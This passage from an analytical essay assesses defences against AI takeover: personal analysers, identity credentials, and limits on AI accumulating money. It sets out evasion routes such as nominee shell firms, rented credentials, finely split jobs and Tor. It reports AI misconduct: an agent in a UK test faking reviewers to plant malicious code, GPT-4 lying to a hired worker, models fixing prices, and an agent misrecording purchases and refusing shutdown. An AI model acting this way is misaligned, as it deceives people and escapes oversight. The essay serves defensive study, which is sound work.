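Buterin also proposes giving everyone an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly less intelligent analyzer on their side. He points to Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone and checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has compared this kind of assistant to a spam filter.

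The comparison fits scams well. A fraudulent link has definite features, and victims usually find out eventually, so developers have plenty of examples to learn from. But people persuaded in a conversation may never decide that anything went wrong. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A personal AI could check claims against outside sources without waiting for the user to become suspicious. It would have more trouble with true claims picked to support one side.

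The same experiments suggest that such an assistant could also help by condensing a persuader's long replies to their main claims. AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write short messages slowly, so condensing its replies might remove some of its advantage. Nobody appears to have tested this. Even if it removed the AI's whole lead, the persuader might still be as effective as a champion debater. The assistant would also gain some power by choosing which claims its user sees.

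That power makes its loyalty important. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo points out that nobody in the scenario's race ending learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain thinks it has. A smaller group might find a method in 2028, but by then OpenBrain and its AIs could hold the group back with regulation and distractions. Kokotajlo challenges Buterin to write his own version of the story, and predicts that Buterin will have trouble saying who builds the analyzers and when.

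Kokotajlo's objection is strong against an analyzer nearly as capable as the persuader, because the analyzer would presumably come from similar training and might be misaligned in similar ways. It is weaker against a tool that looks up a link or compares a quotation with its source, because developers could build one from an older model that people have tested for years. However, this simpler tool is less useful against subtle advice. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks people's ability to evaluate an AI's alignment may matter more than their ability to build an aligned human-level AI themselves. A misaligned AI would have to keep them from finding a reliable test, and he thinks this could significantly constrain an AI that was only somewhat superhuman.

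Kokotajlo and the researcher Tom Davidson also disagree about whether people would notice if an AI neglected to build defenses against itself. Davidson suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against the behavior. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could pursue many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people wouldn't agree on what the omission meant. Davidson doubts that a company would make this much effort. His test still seems worth running because it would take few resources, but an ambiguous result would probably persuade only people who were already worried.

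Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI takeover for decades, asks where he can find an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis. The term loosely describes cases in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to feed someone's delusions. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead of harmful AI, he asks why nobody built such an AI before these cases appeared.

The likely answer doesn't help Buterin much. In experiments, chatbots have persuaded people both to give up conspiracy beliefs and to adopt them, so a lack of persuasive ability probably isn't the main obstacle. Somebody would have to pay for the tool, show that it was safe for people who are ill, and get it to them even though they might not want it. Yudkowsky's example doesn't prove that defenses always arrive late, since spam filters became standard without any government campaign. But people asked for them because spam was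 annoying, and someone who enjoys talking to a manipulative chatbot has no similar reason to ask for protection.

### When the adviser is the persuader

Community Notes and message checkers mainly deal with material from strangers, but people choose their AI advisers and return to them because the advice is usually good. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues left some doubt about whether people would have long political conversations with an AI without being paid. But an adviser doesn't have to attract an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics.

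An AI adviser can also persuade without saying anything false. Suppose a minister asks whether an AI should schedule the country's electricity supply. Her adviser describes three options accurately, gives the most detail about the one that grants the AI more control, and leaves out an engineer's objection. A fact-checker would find no errors. To notice the problem, the minister would need someone who knew about the objection to read the advice before she decided. She would be least likely to ask for a second opinion after years of good advice, which is when a patient misaligned AI would have the most influence.

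Buterin admits that getting everyone to use information defenses would be very hard on the schedule in *AI 2027*, but he says it may not be necessary. If everything important happens within a single election cycle, he argues, the people who most need good tools are the direct decision-makers, meaning politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others in certain companies. He thinks reaching them is much more practical than reaching whole populations, and in his experience many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

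He is right about the numbers. A government could give a few hundred people secure devices, trained staff and several competing advisers, and it wouldn't have to wait for the public to install anything. It is much less clear that the advisers would be independent. Suppose each of three advisers has a 0.2 chance of hiding a particular danger. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three hide it is

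0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If all three learned the same bad habit from similar training data, or are cooperating, it could be as high as 0.2. Abram Demski's doubts about AIs from different companies therefore also apply to a minister's three advisers. Choosing developers with different methods and data would help, and so would including an older model and an expert who works without AI.

Officials could also change how they make decisions, by asking for the best case against a proposal from people who hadn't read the AI's advice and by waiting several days before giving a model any permission that would be hard to withdraw. In the experiments, AI's advantage depended on answering faster than a person could, and a written process with a delay would remove at least that part of it. These are old practices in careful government, and they take time. In *AI 2027*, better advice might have strengthened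 the committee's evidence against Agent-4, but it wouldn't have slowed OpenBrain's Chinese rival.

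## Would identity checks and privacy tools stop an AI from recruiting human helpers?

Most routes to takeover need human helpers at some point, and none of Buterin's three lines deals with recruiting them. Identity checks could make it much harder for an AI to pose as thousands of different people, but they would do far less to stop it from hiring real people, who would pass any test of being human. Checks on the work people are hired to do seem more useful, at least when the work is visibly dangerous.

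### Why people would work for an AI

An AI without a body can write a contract, but it needs a person to carry a package, plug in a server or show a passport at a bank. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) adds that an AI can use a hired person's five senses, for example to learn whether food smells bad. Krook compares such an AI to the planner in a heist film, who tells the rest of the team only what they need to know.

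The simplest way for an AI to get human help is to pay for it. RentAHuman, a website that opened on 1 February 2026, lets software agents post jobs and pay people to do them. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* reports nearly 600,000 registered workers. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes jobs such as counting pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

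These workers often can't tell what their work is for. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) analyzed 303 job posts from the site. In several, the job was to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address where software would collect it. The caller can't know whether the answer will be used for a directory or to plan a burglary. An AI can also lie to workers. In a test before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a hired worker that it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out.

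Other people might help because they believe in the AI or feel attached to it. Krook describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told his chatbot companion in 2021 that he was an assassin and planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan wise and assured him that he could do it. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him on royal grounds, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Chail knew that he was talking to a chatbot, so labeling it as one would have made no difference.

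RentAHuman is better evidence that people are willing to work for AI than that AI can manage a workforce. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the posts, about a third, came from software rather than a web browser, but a person may have been directing the software. Only 37 jobs were marked complete, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling them. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator now mentions more ambitious uses, including an AI-managed laundromat.

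### The agent that invented its own reviewers

The clearest case of an AI putting pressure on a real person comes from AISI, the British institute whose hacking tests were discussed earlier. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

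In the most serious run, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to win them over. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one fake account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. A maintainer still refused the code.

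The agent also tried to recruit other AIs by posting public messages that offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

AISI had made this behavior easier by giving the agents open internet access, switching off the developers' filters against hacking and never telling the agents not to deceive people. In some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules, though agents also misbehaved when the prompt was correct. AISI isn't sure that the agent understood it was dealing with real people. But nobody had asked it to deceive anyone, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the attempt from succeeding.

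### How proof of personhood works

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human, ideally without revealing which one. It is meant to stop tricks like the fake reviewers. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to use it to track that person across websites, even if the issuer and the websites share their records.

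Zero-knowledge proofs can meet both requirements at once, because they convince someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In a standard illustration, a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball and doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Each time, a friend who can see the colors tells him whether he swapped them. A friend who was guessing would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million tries. After enough correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

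A typical credential system has three steps:

1. **Issuing.** A woman visits an issuer in person, and the issuer checks that she is human and hasn't enrolled before. Her phone chooses a long random secret, s, and scrambles it with a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The issuer adds the result, H(s), to a public list. The secret stays on her phone.
2. **Showing.** When she joins a website, her phone combines the secret with the site's name to make a pseudonym, H(s, site). It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that she knows a secret whose scrambled form is on the list, and that the pseudonym comes from the same secret. The site doesn't learn which entry on the list is hers.
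3. **Limiting.** If she tries to open a second account on the site, her phone can only produce the same pseudonym, so the site turns her away. Another site sees a different pseudonym and can't connect the two.

The issuer could be a government office that gives one credential to each holder of a tax number, and it needn't collect biometric data. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that no single one controls who counts as a person. Someone could then hold one credential from each issuer, but the total would stay small.

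The design relies on AI being unable to pass as a person face to face or break strong cryptography. As far as is publicly known, the recent AI attacks on cryptography don't let anyone forge a credential. If the software project had required credentials, the agent in AISI's test couldn't have created its two reviewers without two real people.

### World ID in practice

The largest system of this kind is World ID, from a company that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's eyes and face. The company says the Orb turns the iris pattern into a code, checks that no earlier visitor had the same code, and sends the encrypted images to the person's phone (Forrester, *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*).

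About 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The total, which comes from the company, is about 0.2 percent of the world's population. A website that required World ID would therefore lose nearly all its users. Most sites that adopt it will presumably make it optional, and an AI can then join as one of the many unverified users.

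Scanning the eyes of billions of people would also meet resistance. Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks* describes an ongoing conflict with data regulators, including a Chilean ruling against the company for collecting biometric data from minors. Some people also seem to have enrolled only to sell their World IDs. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* reports allegations from the project's early days that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to sign up and then sell their IDs for cash.

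### What it might cost to rent a human

A credential shows that a person was present at enrollment, but not who is using the account now or on whose instructions. An AI could pay someone to enroll and hand over the phone, or to keep the phone and approve whatever the AI requests. World is working with the software companies Okta and Vercel on tools to show that a real person approved an AI agent's action, but a paid approver would satisfy them too.

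There seems to be no reliable public price for renting a credential, but there are prices for similar things. *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged a black market in verified World accounts. According to Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics*, his evidence was a screenshot of accounts on sale for as little as $0.50, which is weak support for a price. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a shop selling ready-made Gmail accounts from about $1.37. The other prices below are the pay offered in job posts on RentAHuman.

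Suppose an AI can do $10 worth of freelance work a day through each account. The $10 figure is invented, and probably low for an AI that works around the clock.

| What the AI buys | Price | Cost of 1,000 | Time for an account to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified World account (one screenshot) | $0.50 | $500 | About an hour |
| Ready-made Gmail account | $1.37 | $1,370 | About 3 hours |
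| Sign-up at a cryptocurrency exchange, with identity check | $3–5 | $3,000–5,000 | Half a day or less |
| New email and phone account | $12–15 | $12,000–15,000 | 1 to 2 days |
| Verified financial account | $150 | $150,000 | 15 days |

Even at the highest price, an account that lasts a month earns back twice its cost. An account that helped the AI get malicious code into widely used software could be worth far more. The price of renting a human therefore wouldn't deter an AI that already had some money.

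Issuers can make it harder to rent credentials. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Balancing online trustworthiness and anonymity with personhood credentials* notes that Adler and colleagues want issuers to limit the damage from transferred or stolen credentials. One method would be to require a new face scan every day, so the AI would have to keep the person on call. Mehta and Deshkumar found a client offering $60 an hour for someone to impersonate another person in job interviews and daily meetings. At that rate, a five-minute scan costs $5 a day, or half of what the account earns in the example. Daily scans would make some rentals unprofitable, but they would also annoy honest users.

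Credentials do limit scale, because an AI that could otherwise create a million fake citizens for almost nothing would need a million real people. At $15 each, they would cost $15 million, and the AI would leave a million witnesses. If each helper independently has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting something suspicious, the chance that none of n helpers does is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 97 percent for 30 helpers but only 5 percent for 3,000. So proof of personhood offers decent protection for online petitions, product reviews and Community Notes, where an attacker needs large numbers, but very little against an AI that needs one technician with access to the right building. The workers who phoned the library would have had nothing suspicious to report, however many of them there were.

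### Checking the client and the job

One proposal is to tell workers when their client is an AI. RentAHuman's records labeled the client "human" in 300 of the 303 posts that Mehta and Deshkumar collected, including every post that came from software. They recommend accurate labels and a notice of how each job reached the site. That would help workers who object to working for an AI, but many apparently don't, since hundreds of thousands of people have registered on the site, which advertises that AIs do the hiring. A misaligned AI could also pay a person to post its jobs, and the label "human" would then be technically correct.

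Identity checks on whoever pays seem more promising. To hire through ordinary platforms, an agent needs a credit card or a login, which at present usually comes from its user. If platforms had to verify a responsible person or company behind each payment, an AI acting without its user's knowledge would have to misuse that user's identity or find somebody to stand in, and either would leave a record. A platform could also notice if one client hired 400 couriers in a week. But a stand-in could again get the AI past the check, and an AI that controlled a properly registered company would pass.

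Krook proposes strict liability for both users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. Under the English rules he discusses, a worker's guilt depends largely on what they knew, so someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime may not be liable. Strict liability would give a courier good reason to refuse a sealed box from an anonymous client. It's less clear how it would affect the person who phones a library, and it would be unfair to punish them for failing to guess the purpose of the call.

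A platform can screen job posts without knowing who the client is. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules for this, such as flagging posts that ask for new accounts or move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts, and by their count only one was a false alarm. These results probably overstate the rules' accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after studying the same posts, and their own breakdown of abuse by type covers only about 35 cases. Still, some posts were so blatant that almost any screening would have caught them, such as one from a client who wanted workers to create up to 100 accounts.

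Laboratories and their suppliers can check both the customer and the order. The customer checks in the new American policy on synthetic DNA would stop an AI that had only a false name and a rented mailbox. They probably wouldn't stop a bribed or deceived scientist ordering through a real university. Screening the sequence would work equally well in both cases, provided the software recognized the danger. A laboratory that does experiments for outside clients could similarly check what a procedure would produce before checking who wants it. The maintainer in AISI's test was likewise safe because someone looked at the code, which was malicious no matter how many reviewers the agent invented.

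Screening works only when a single job contains enough of the plan to look dangerous. In one scheme Mehta and Deshkumar describe, one worker creates verified accounts and another speaks for them in professional settings, and neither needs to know that the other exists. An AI that divides a project finely enough could make each job look harmless to its screener. This would take more time and require coordinating more helpers, so screening would slow the AI down even where it failed to expose it.

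### Privacy for people and for AIs

Privacy tools include encrypted messaging, software that keeps data on the owner's device, and networks such as Tor that disguise where internet traffic comes from. Buterin counts several privacy tools as defensive technology, particularly zero-knowledge proofs. Such tools can hinder recruitment because pressuring people often requires private information about them. An AI can't threaten to reveal an affair or a debt that it doesn't know about, and it can't easily identify an engineer at a power company who needs money if the engineer's bank records are private.

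Privacy tools probably help more against blackmail than against persuasion, since personal information barely helped AI in the 2025 persuasion experiments. They also can't hide what people have published about themselves or data that has already leaked. The agent in AISI's test researched the software maintainers before it approached them, and they could hardly have hidden their work on a public project.

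Privacy tools can also protect the AI. AISI's agent used Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions, but AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, which exposed the whole episode. The team contained the agents within about an hour. Tor traffic stood out on a research institute's network, but it might not on a network where many people use it every day. Private payments could similarly hide that one client was behind 400 separate jobs.

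Personhood credentials prevent websites from linking a person's pseudonyms, so a dissident can post on a forum without her employer finding out. An AI that rents her credential gets the same protection. It can open one account on each of 50 sites, which brings a $15 rental down to 30 cents per account. If one site catches and bans it, that site cannot warn the other 49.

Cryptography can ease this conflict somewhat. For example, a hiring platform could let each credential produce only 20 valid hiring tokens a month, and the client would use one token per hire without revealing a name. An AI would need 50 rented credentials to hire 1,000 people in a month. This limit would be a real obstacle only if credentials were hard to rent, but ordinary clients would lose very little privacy.

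The alternative is to give up anonymity and require a legal identity for everything. In October 2026, Buterin warned against a future of heavily restricted AI models, identity checks for every kind of interaction and routine intrusive surveillance. According to iProUP, he fears that people could become second-, third- or fourth-class citizens in their access to AI, depending on their credentials and nationality. He was writing about who may use AI models, and his objection is weaker against checking the identity of someone who wants to order DNA or hire hundreds of strangers. Banks already ask customers for identification, and most people put up with it.

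His warning is a stronger argument against universal checks, because a misaligned AI could take control of the system that ran them. It could use a database linking everyone's legal identity to everything they do online to work out whom to approach and what they were afraid of. If it could also issue and cancel identities, it could create as many fake people as it liked and lock out anyone who got in its way.

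## What stops an AI from accumulating money, computing power and influence?

Buterin's three lines would not stop an AI from getting rich by mostly legal means. The current obstacles are that AI systems are still poor at running businesses, and that banks, landlords and cloud companies usually want a person or a registered company to sign the contract. The first obstacle will probably shrink as AI improves. Governments could strengthen the second by checking who rents computers, opens accounts and owns companies, but Buterin is wary of such checks.

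Suppose a misaligned AI has a copy running on rented servers that its developer doesn't know about. The copy sells programming or translation services and invests what it earns. 80,000 Hours suggests it could also make money through high-speed trading or by gaining influence over wealthy people. It sets up companies whose official owners are people it pays, and the companies rent more computers to run more copies, which earn more money. Eventually the AI donates to universities and political campaigns and hires lobbyists to oppose any law that would make AI systems easier to shut down. By the end, so many jobs, services and politicians depend on the AI that nobody can remove it. This route is deliberate, unlike the gradual loss of human influence that could occur without any AI planning it.

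Hardening does little to block this route, because the AI doesn't have to break into anything. A cloud company with perfectly secure servers still rents them to paying customers. A bank with formally verified payment software will process the AI's transfers more reliably. Everyone who deals with the AI does so voluntarily and usually gains from it, whether they receive working code, rent or a donation. They would lose those benefits if the AI disappeared, so it can become hard to remove well before it threatens anyone.

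### How fast a fortune could grow

The speed depends mainly on how much more a copy earns than it costs to run. If a month of computing for one copy costs $1,000 and the copy earns $1,100, an AI that spends all its income on more copies grows by 10 percent a month. At a monthly growth rate g, money multiplies a thousandfold in

n = ln(1000) / ln(1 + g) months

At 10 percent growth a month, $1 million becomes $1 billion in about 72 months, and at 30 percent it takes about 26 months. A billion dollars is nearly a quarter of what all organizations together spent lobbying the US federal government in 2024, by OpenSecrets' count. That much money doesn't buy control of a country, but it could give a lot of influence to an AI that cared about only one or two laws.

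No business keeps up such growth for long. A thousand copies selling translations will have more trouble finding customers than the first copy did, and large trades move market prices against the trader. In the example, a 9 percent fall in what each copy earns ends the growth. If many people can run similar models, they will offer the same services, and the price of any job an AI can do should fall toward the cost of the computing it requires. Distributing AI widely, which Buterin wants for other reasons, therefore makes this route harder.

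A bank, court or cloud company could also interrupt the growth by discovering one of the AI's firms and taking everything that firm owns. Suppose each firm has a 3 percent chance of this happening each month. An AI with a single firm would probably lose it before reaching $1 billion. But an AI could divide its money among many small firms and use the remaining firms' earnings to replace the ones it loses. If the losses are independent, it would then lose about 3 percent of its money a month, which would slow its growth without stopping it.

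| Monthly growth | Months from $1 million to $1 billion | Chance that a single firm lasts that long | Months with many small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 142 | 1% | 377 |
| 10% | 72 | 11% | 107 |
| 20% | 38 | 32% | 45 |
| 30% | 26 | 45% | 30 |

The numbers are invented, but they suggest that catching firms one at a time is a serious obstacle only to an AI that grows slowly. Investigators would do much better if the first firm they caught led them to the others.

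### What AI businesses have managed so far

In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend*, its first account of the experiment, that it would not hire Claudius.

In a second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks with a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London, according to a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. But people still approved its purchases, stocked its shelves and rescued it from bad decisions. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of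 onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Claudius also announced that an employee had become the company's chief executive, after another employee misled it about a vote, and an AI so easily misled would have trouble keeping a large amount of money even if it could make it.

Andon Labs has since tried a full-size shop. It signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna also wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports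 that by September, about five months after the shop opened, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. That is a decline of about 10 percent a month, although some of the money presumably went on opening the shop.

Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, is more optimistic about simpler businesses. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as doubting that humans can run a vending machine much better than AI can. He thinks AI might be able to run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five. He has a commercial interest in these predictions, because Andon Labs has opened a waiting list for software meant to run any company autonomously. In a trial with about 25 journalists, one of the company's agents lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It also refused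 to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The refusal is weak evidence of self-preservation, since the journalists were deliberately trying to break the agent and it refused several of their other requests too.

Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. The score is the model's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a version from the summer of 2026 in which several models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average of $11,182. The two figures aren't directly comparable because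 rivals take customers, but an AI trying to get rich in the real world would also have rivals.

In the real-world experiments, a company also did what an AI can't legally do for itself. Andon Labs signed Luna's lease and formally employs its staff. AISI has tested some of the skills an AI would need to operate without such help. Its RepliBench tests divide self-replication into obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new machines, and keeping the copies running. In AISI's controlled tests, success rates rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. On RepliBench, the models of early 2025 could rent cloud servers but struggled with identity checks and with keeping copies running reliably.

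These results come from simplified tasks that the models mostly attempted separately. A model that succeeded 60 percent of the time at each of the four stages would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴), and a failure outside the laboratory might alert its developer. But the increase took only two years, and the experiments with shops began less than two years ago, so it would be unwise to assume that AI will stay bad at business.

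### What d/acc offers against this route

Liability comes closest to stopping an AI from accumulating resources. Buterin expects user liability to push developers toward "mecha suits for the human mind" and away from self-sustaining artificial life, the kind of AI he considers most likely to go rogue. An AI that pays for its own computing fits his description of what to avoid. But people can sue only after they have been harmed, and an AI that sells decent translations hasn't harmed anyone. By the time it does, the legal owner of its companies may be a nominee with no money to pay damages.

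Buterin's proposal to make equipment owners liable might also help, though it is unclear whether it would cover a cloud company that rented servers to the AI as an ordinary customer. If it did, cloud companies would have a strong reason to identify their customers. Buterin would probably object to universal identity checks, since he wants to place liability close to the user partly to avoid them.

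### Would Ethereum help an AI do business?

Some of Buterin's other plans could make accumulation easier. In a post on 9 February 2026, he proposed Ethereum as an economic layer for AI, where bots could hire other bots, put up deposits and eventually settle disputes (ForkLog, *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum*, 2026). Anyone with the cryptographic key to an Ethereum account can control it, so software can hold money there without a name or a bank. A program on the blockchain can hold a client's payment and a worker's deposit until the job is finished, so they don't have to trust each other. According to Coinspeaker (2026), the ERC-8004 standard gives agents a common way to find and review one another, pay for jobs and verify the work.

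A misaligned AI could use all of this to earn and spend money without a human to hold accounts for it, as long as the other party accepts cryptocurrency. Buterin also wants people to be able to pay for remote AI models without revealing that successive requests come from the same customer. Like other privacy tools, this would protect AIs as well as people, including an AI that buys another model's help with a plan by asking one harmless-looking question at a time.

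He has serious reasons for wanting these tools. In his February post, he rejects both a future in which AI leaves everyone with nothing to do and one in which authoritarian structures permanently take power from ordinary people. Decentralized AI systems need a way to trade with one another to be an alternative to a few large companies, and people need private ways to use models they can't run at home. He writes that his view of advanced AI is about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration".

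Buterin opposes AIs that live on their own earnings. When a developer called Sigil described an agent that could earn money, improve itself and make copies of itself without people, Buterin told him, "Bro, this is wrong." ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) reports his argument that moving AIs further from human feedback produces "slop" instead of useful work today, and will raise the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

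Ethereum handles a payment from Sigil's agent the same way as one from a bot that buys groceries for its owner. Buterin is also promoting a change called FOCIL, which would make payments harder to block. Currently, whoever assembles the next block of transactions can leave some out. Under FOCIL, several randomly chosen participants could each require the block to include a short list of transactions, so a payment would go through almost immediately even if every block's assembler wanted to exclude it. This would protect a dissident whose government wanted to cut off her money, but it would also protect an AI's payments even after people had identified the AI.

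For now the effect is probably small, because an AI can already hold cryptocurrency and most sellers still want ordinary money. Exchanges between the two usually check their customers' identities, and investigators can follow payments on Ethereum's public record unless the sender uses privacy tools. New agents would also start without a reputation or money for large deposits, which should slow them a little. The risk would be much greater if an AI could earn money, hire workers and rent computers entirely in cryptocurrency, because it could then avoid the exchanges.

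### Checks on chips, customers and owners

Most proposals that would directly limit accumulation come from outside d/acc. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons. Sellers would need licenses to export the chips, inspectors would check that buyers still had them, and the chips could confirm their location and stop working if someone moved them without permission. The main purpose is to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile states, but tracking would also make it harder for an AI to build a secret data center.

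Tracking chips does little against an AI that rents them, because the chips stay where the government expects them to be. Buterin's hardware pause would affect rented chips, but only by shutting down nearly everyone else's too. A narrower measure would require cloud companies to check their customers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed this in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Egan and Heim were concerned with customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced models. An AI that ran many ordinary copies could rent a small amount from each of 50 companies and stay below any such threshold, unless the companies compared their records. It could also rent through a company registered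 in the US, which the Commerce Department's proposed rule wouldn't treat as foreign.

Banks already check their customers and report suspicious payments under anti-money-laundering rules, for which the Financial Action Task Force sets international standards. These rules are mainly meant to catch the proceeds of crime, so money that an AI earned legally, such as by translating manuals, would not look suspicious. The rules could still help if the AI had stolen its starting money, or if it moved money among its companies in patterns that resembled laundering.

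Ownership disclosure would help investigators who found one of the AI's firms to find the others. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring most small US companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the US. Even a complete register would list nominees whom the AI had told to claim the companies as their own. But it would show if one person supposedly owned 40 unrelated firms, and to avoid this the AI would have to recruit more nominees. Lying to the register would also be a crime, which would give prosecutors a reason to question the nominees and perhaps seize the firms.

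Legislators can also bar AI systems from owning anything. Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its government to recognize AI as a legal person, so an AI there can't hold property or sue in its own name. The law professor Shawn Bayern has described a possible way around such rules. Someone founds a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns, leaving the company without human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement, but an AI wouldn't need it if a cooperative nominee held property on its behalf.

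Refusing AIs legal personhood may also have a drawback. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AIs that could own property and make enforceable contracts would have more to gain from trading with people and less reason to fight them. This is a good argument about an AI that would otherwise attack, but it is less reassuring about one that planned to get rich peacefully. With property rights, that AI would not need nominees to hold its assets, and courts would have to protect its fortune.

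### Competition and existing law

Some people think none of this is necessary, because competition and law already limit how large any one actor can grow. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours article argues that if an AI accumulates power slowly, other AIs with different goals will have time to appear, and the AIs will probably see one another as their greatest threats. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, observed in July that the leading AI companies overtake one another every month or two and that none has a lead it can sustain. An AI with rivals about as capable as it is will struggle to earn much more than its computing costs.

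This assumes that AIs compete rather than collude. In the competitive version of Vending-Bench, models that could email one another under pseudonyms began to coordinate prices once they learned their machines would share a busy street. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that Claude models lied to suppliers, invented quotes from competitors and fixed prices far more often than other companies' leading models. Anthropic's Mythos made a rival dependent on it for supplies and could then dictate the rival's prices.

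At least some of these models had been told to do whatever it took to maximize their bank balance, so the results are weak evidence of how they would behave with a more sensible goal. The collusion was also unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, and the earlier GPT-5.5 won its round largely by charging less. AI cartels may therefore break down as human ones do, because each member can gain by cheating. Collusion among copies of a single misaligned AI would be more stable if they shared a goal, because they would have little reason to cheat one another.

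Competition also hasn't prevented some human companies from becoming enormous, and the law responds to them slowly. The US government sued Google over its dominance in online search in October 2020, and the court didn't rule that Google had broken the law until August 2024. An AI whose money grew 30 percent a month could turn $1 million into $1 billion in a little over two years. Courts can freeze assets within days when they have evidence of a crime, but that gives a patient AI a reason to obey the law until it is too influential to prosecute. If the AI split its business among hundreds of apparently separate firms, antitrust officials would also have to discover that they had the same owner. Competition and law will probably contain an AI that is about as good at business as its rivals, but they offer much less protection against one that is far better and obeys the law.

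## Do robots and military systems open routes that civilian defense does not reach?

An AI that owned companies and data centers would still depend on people to keep the power stations running. Robots could end that dependence, and captured weapons could give the AI force to use against anyone who resisted. Buterin's three lines do little to prevent either. The measures most likely to help are mechanical switches, separate radio links and limits on software updates, and armies would have to agree to adopt them.

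### Who would run the power stations?

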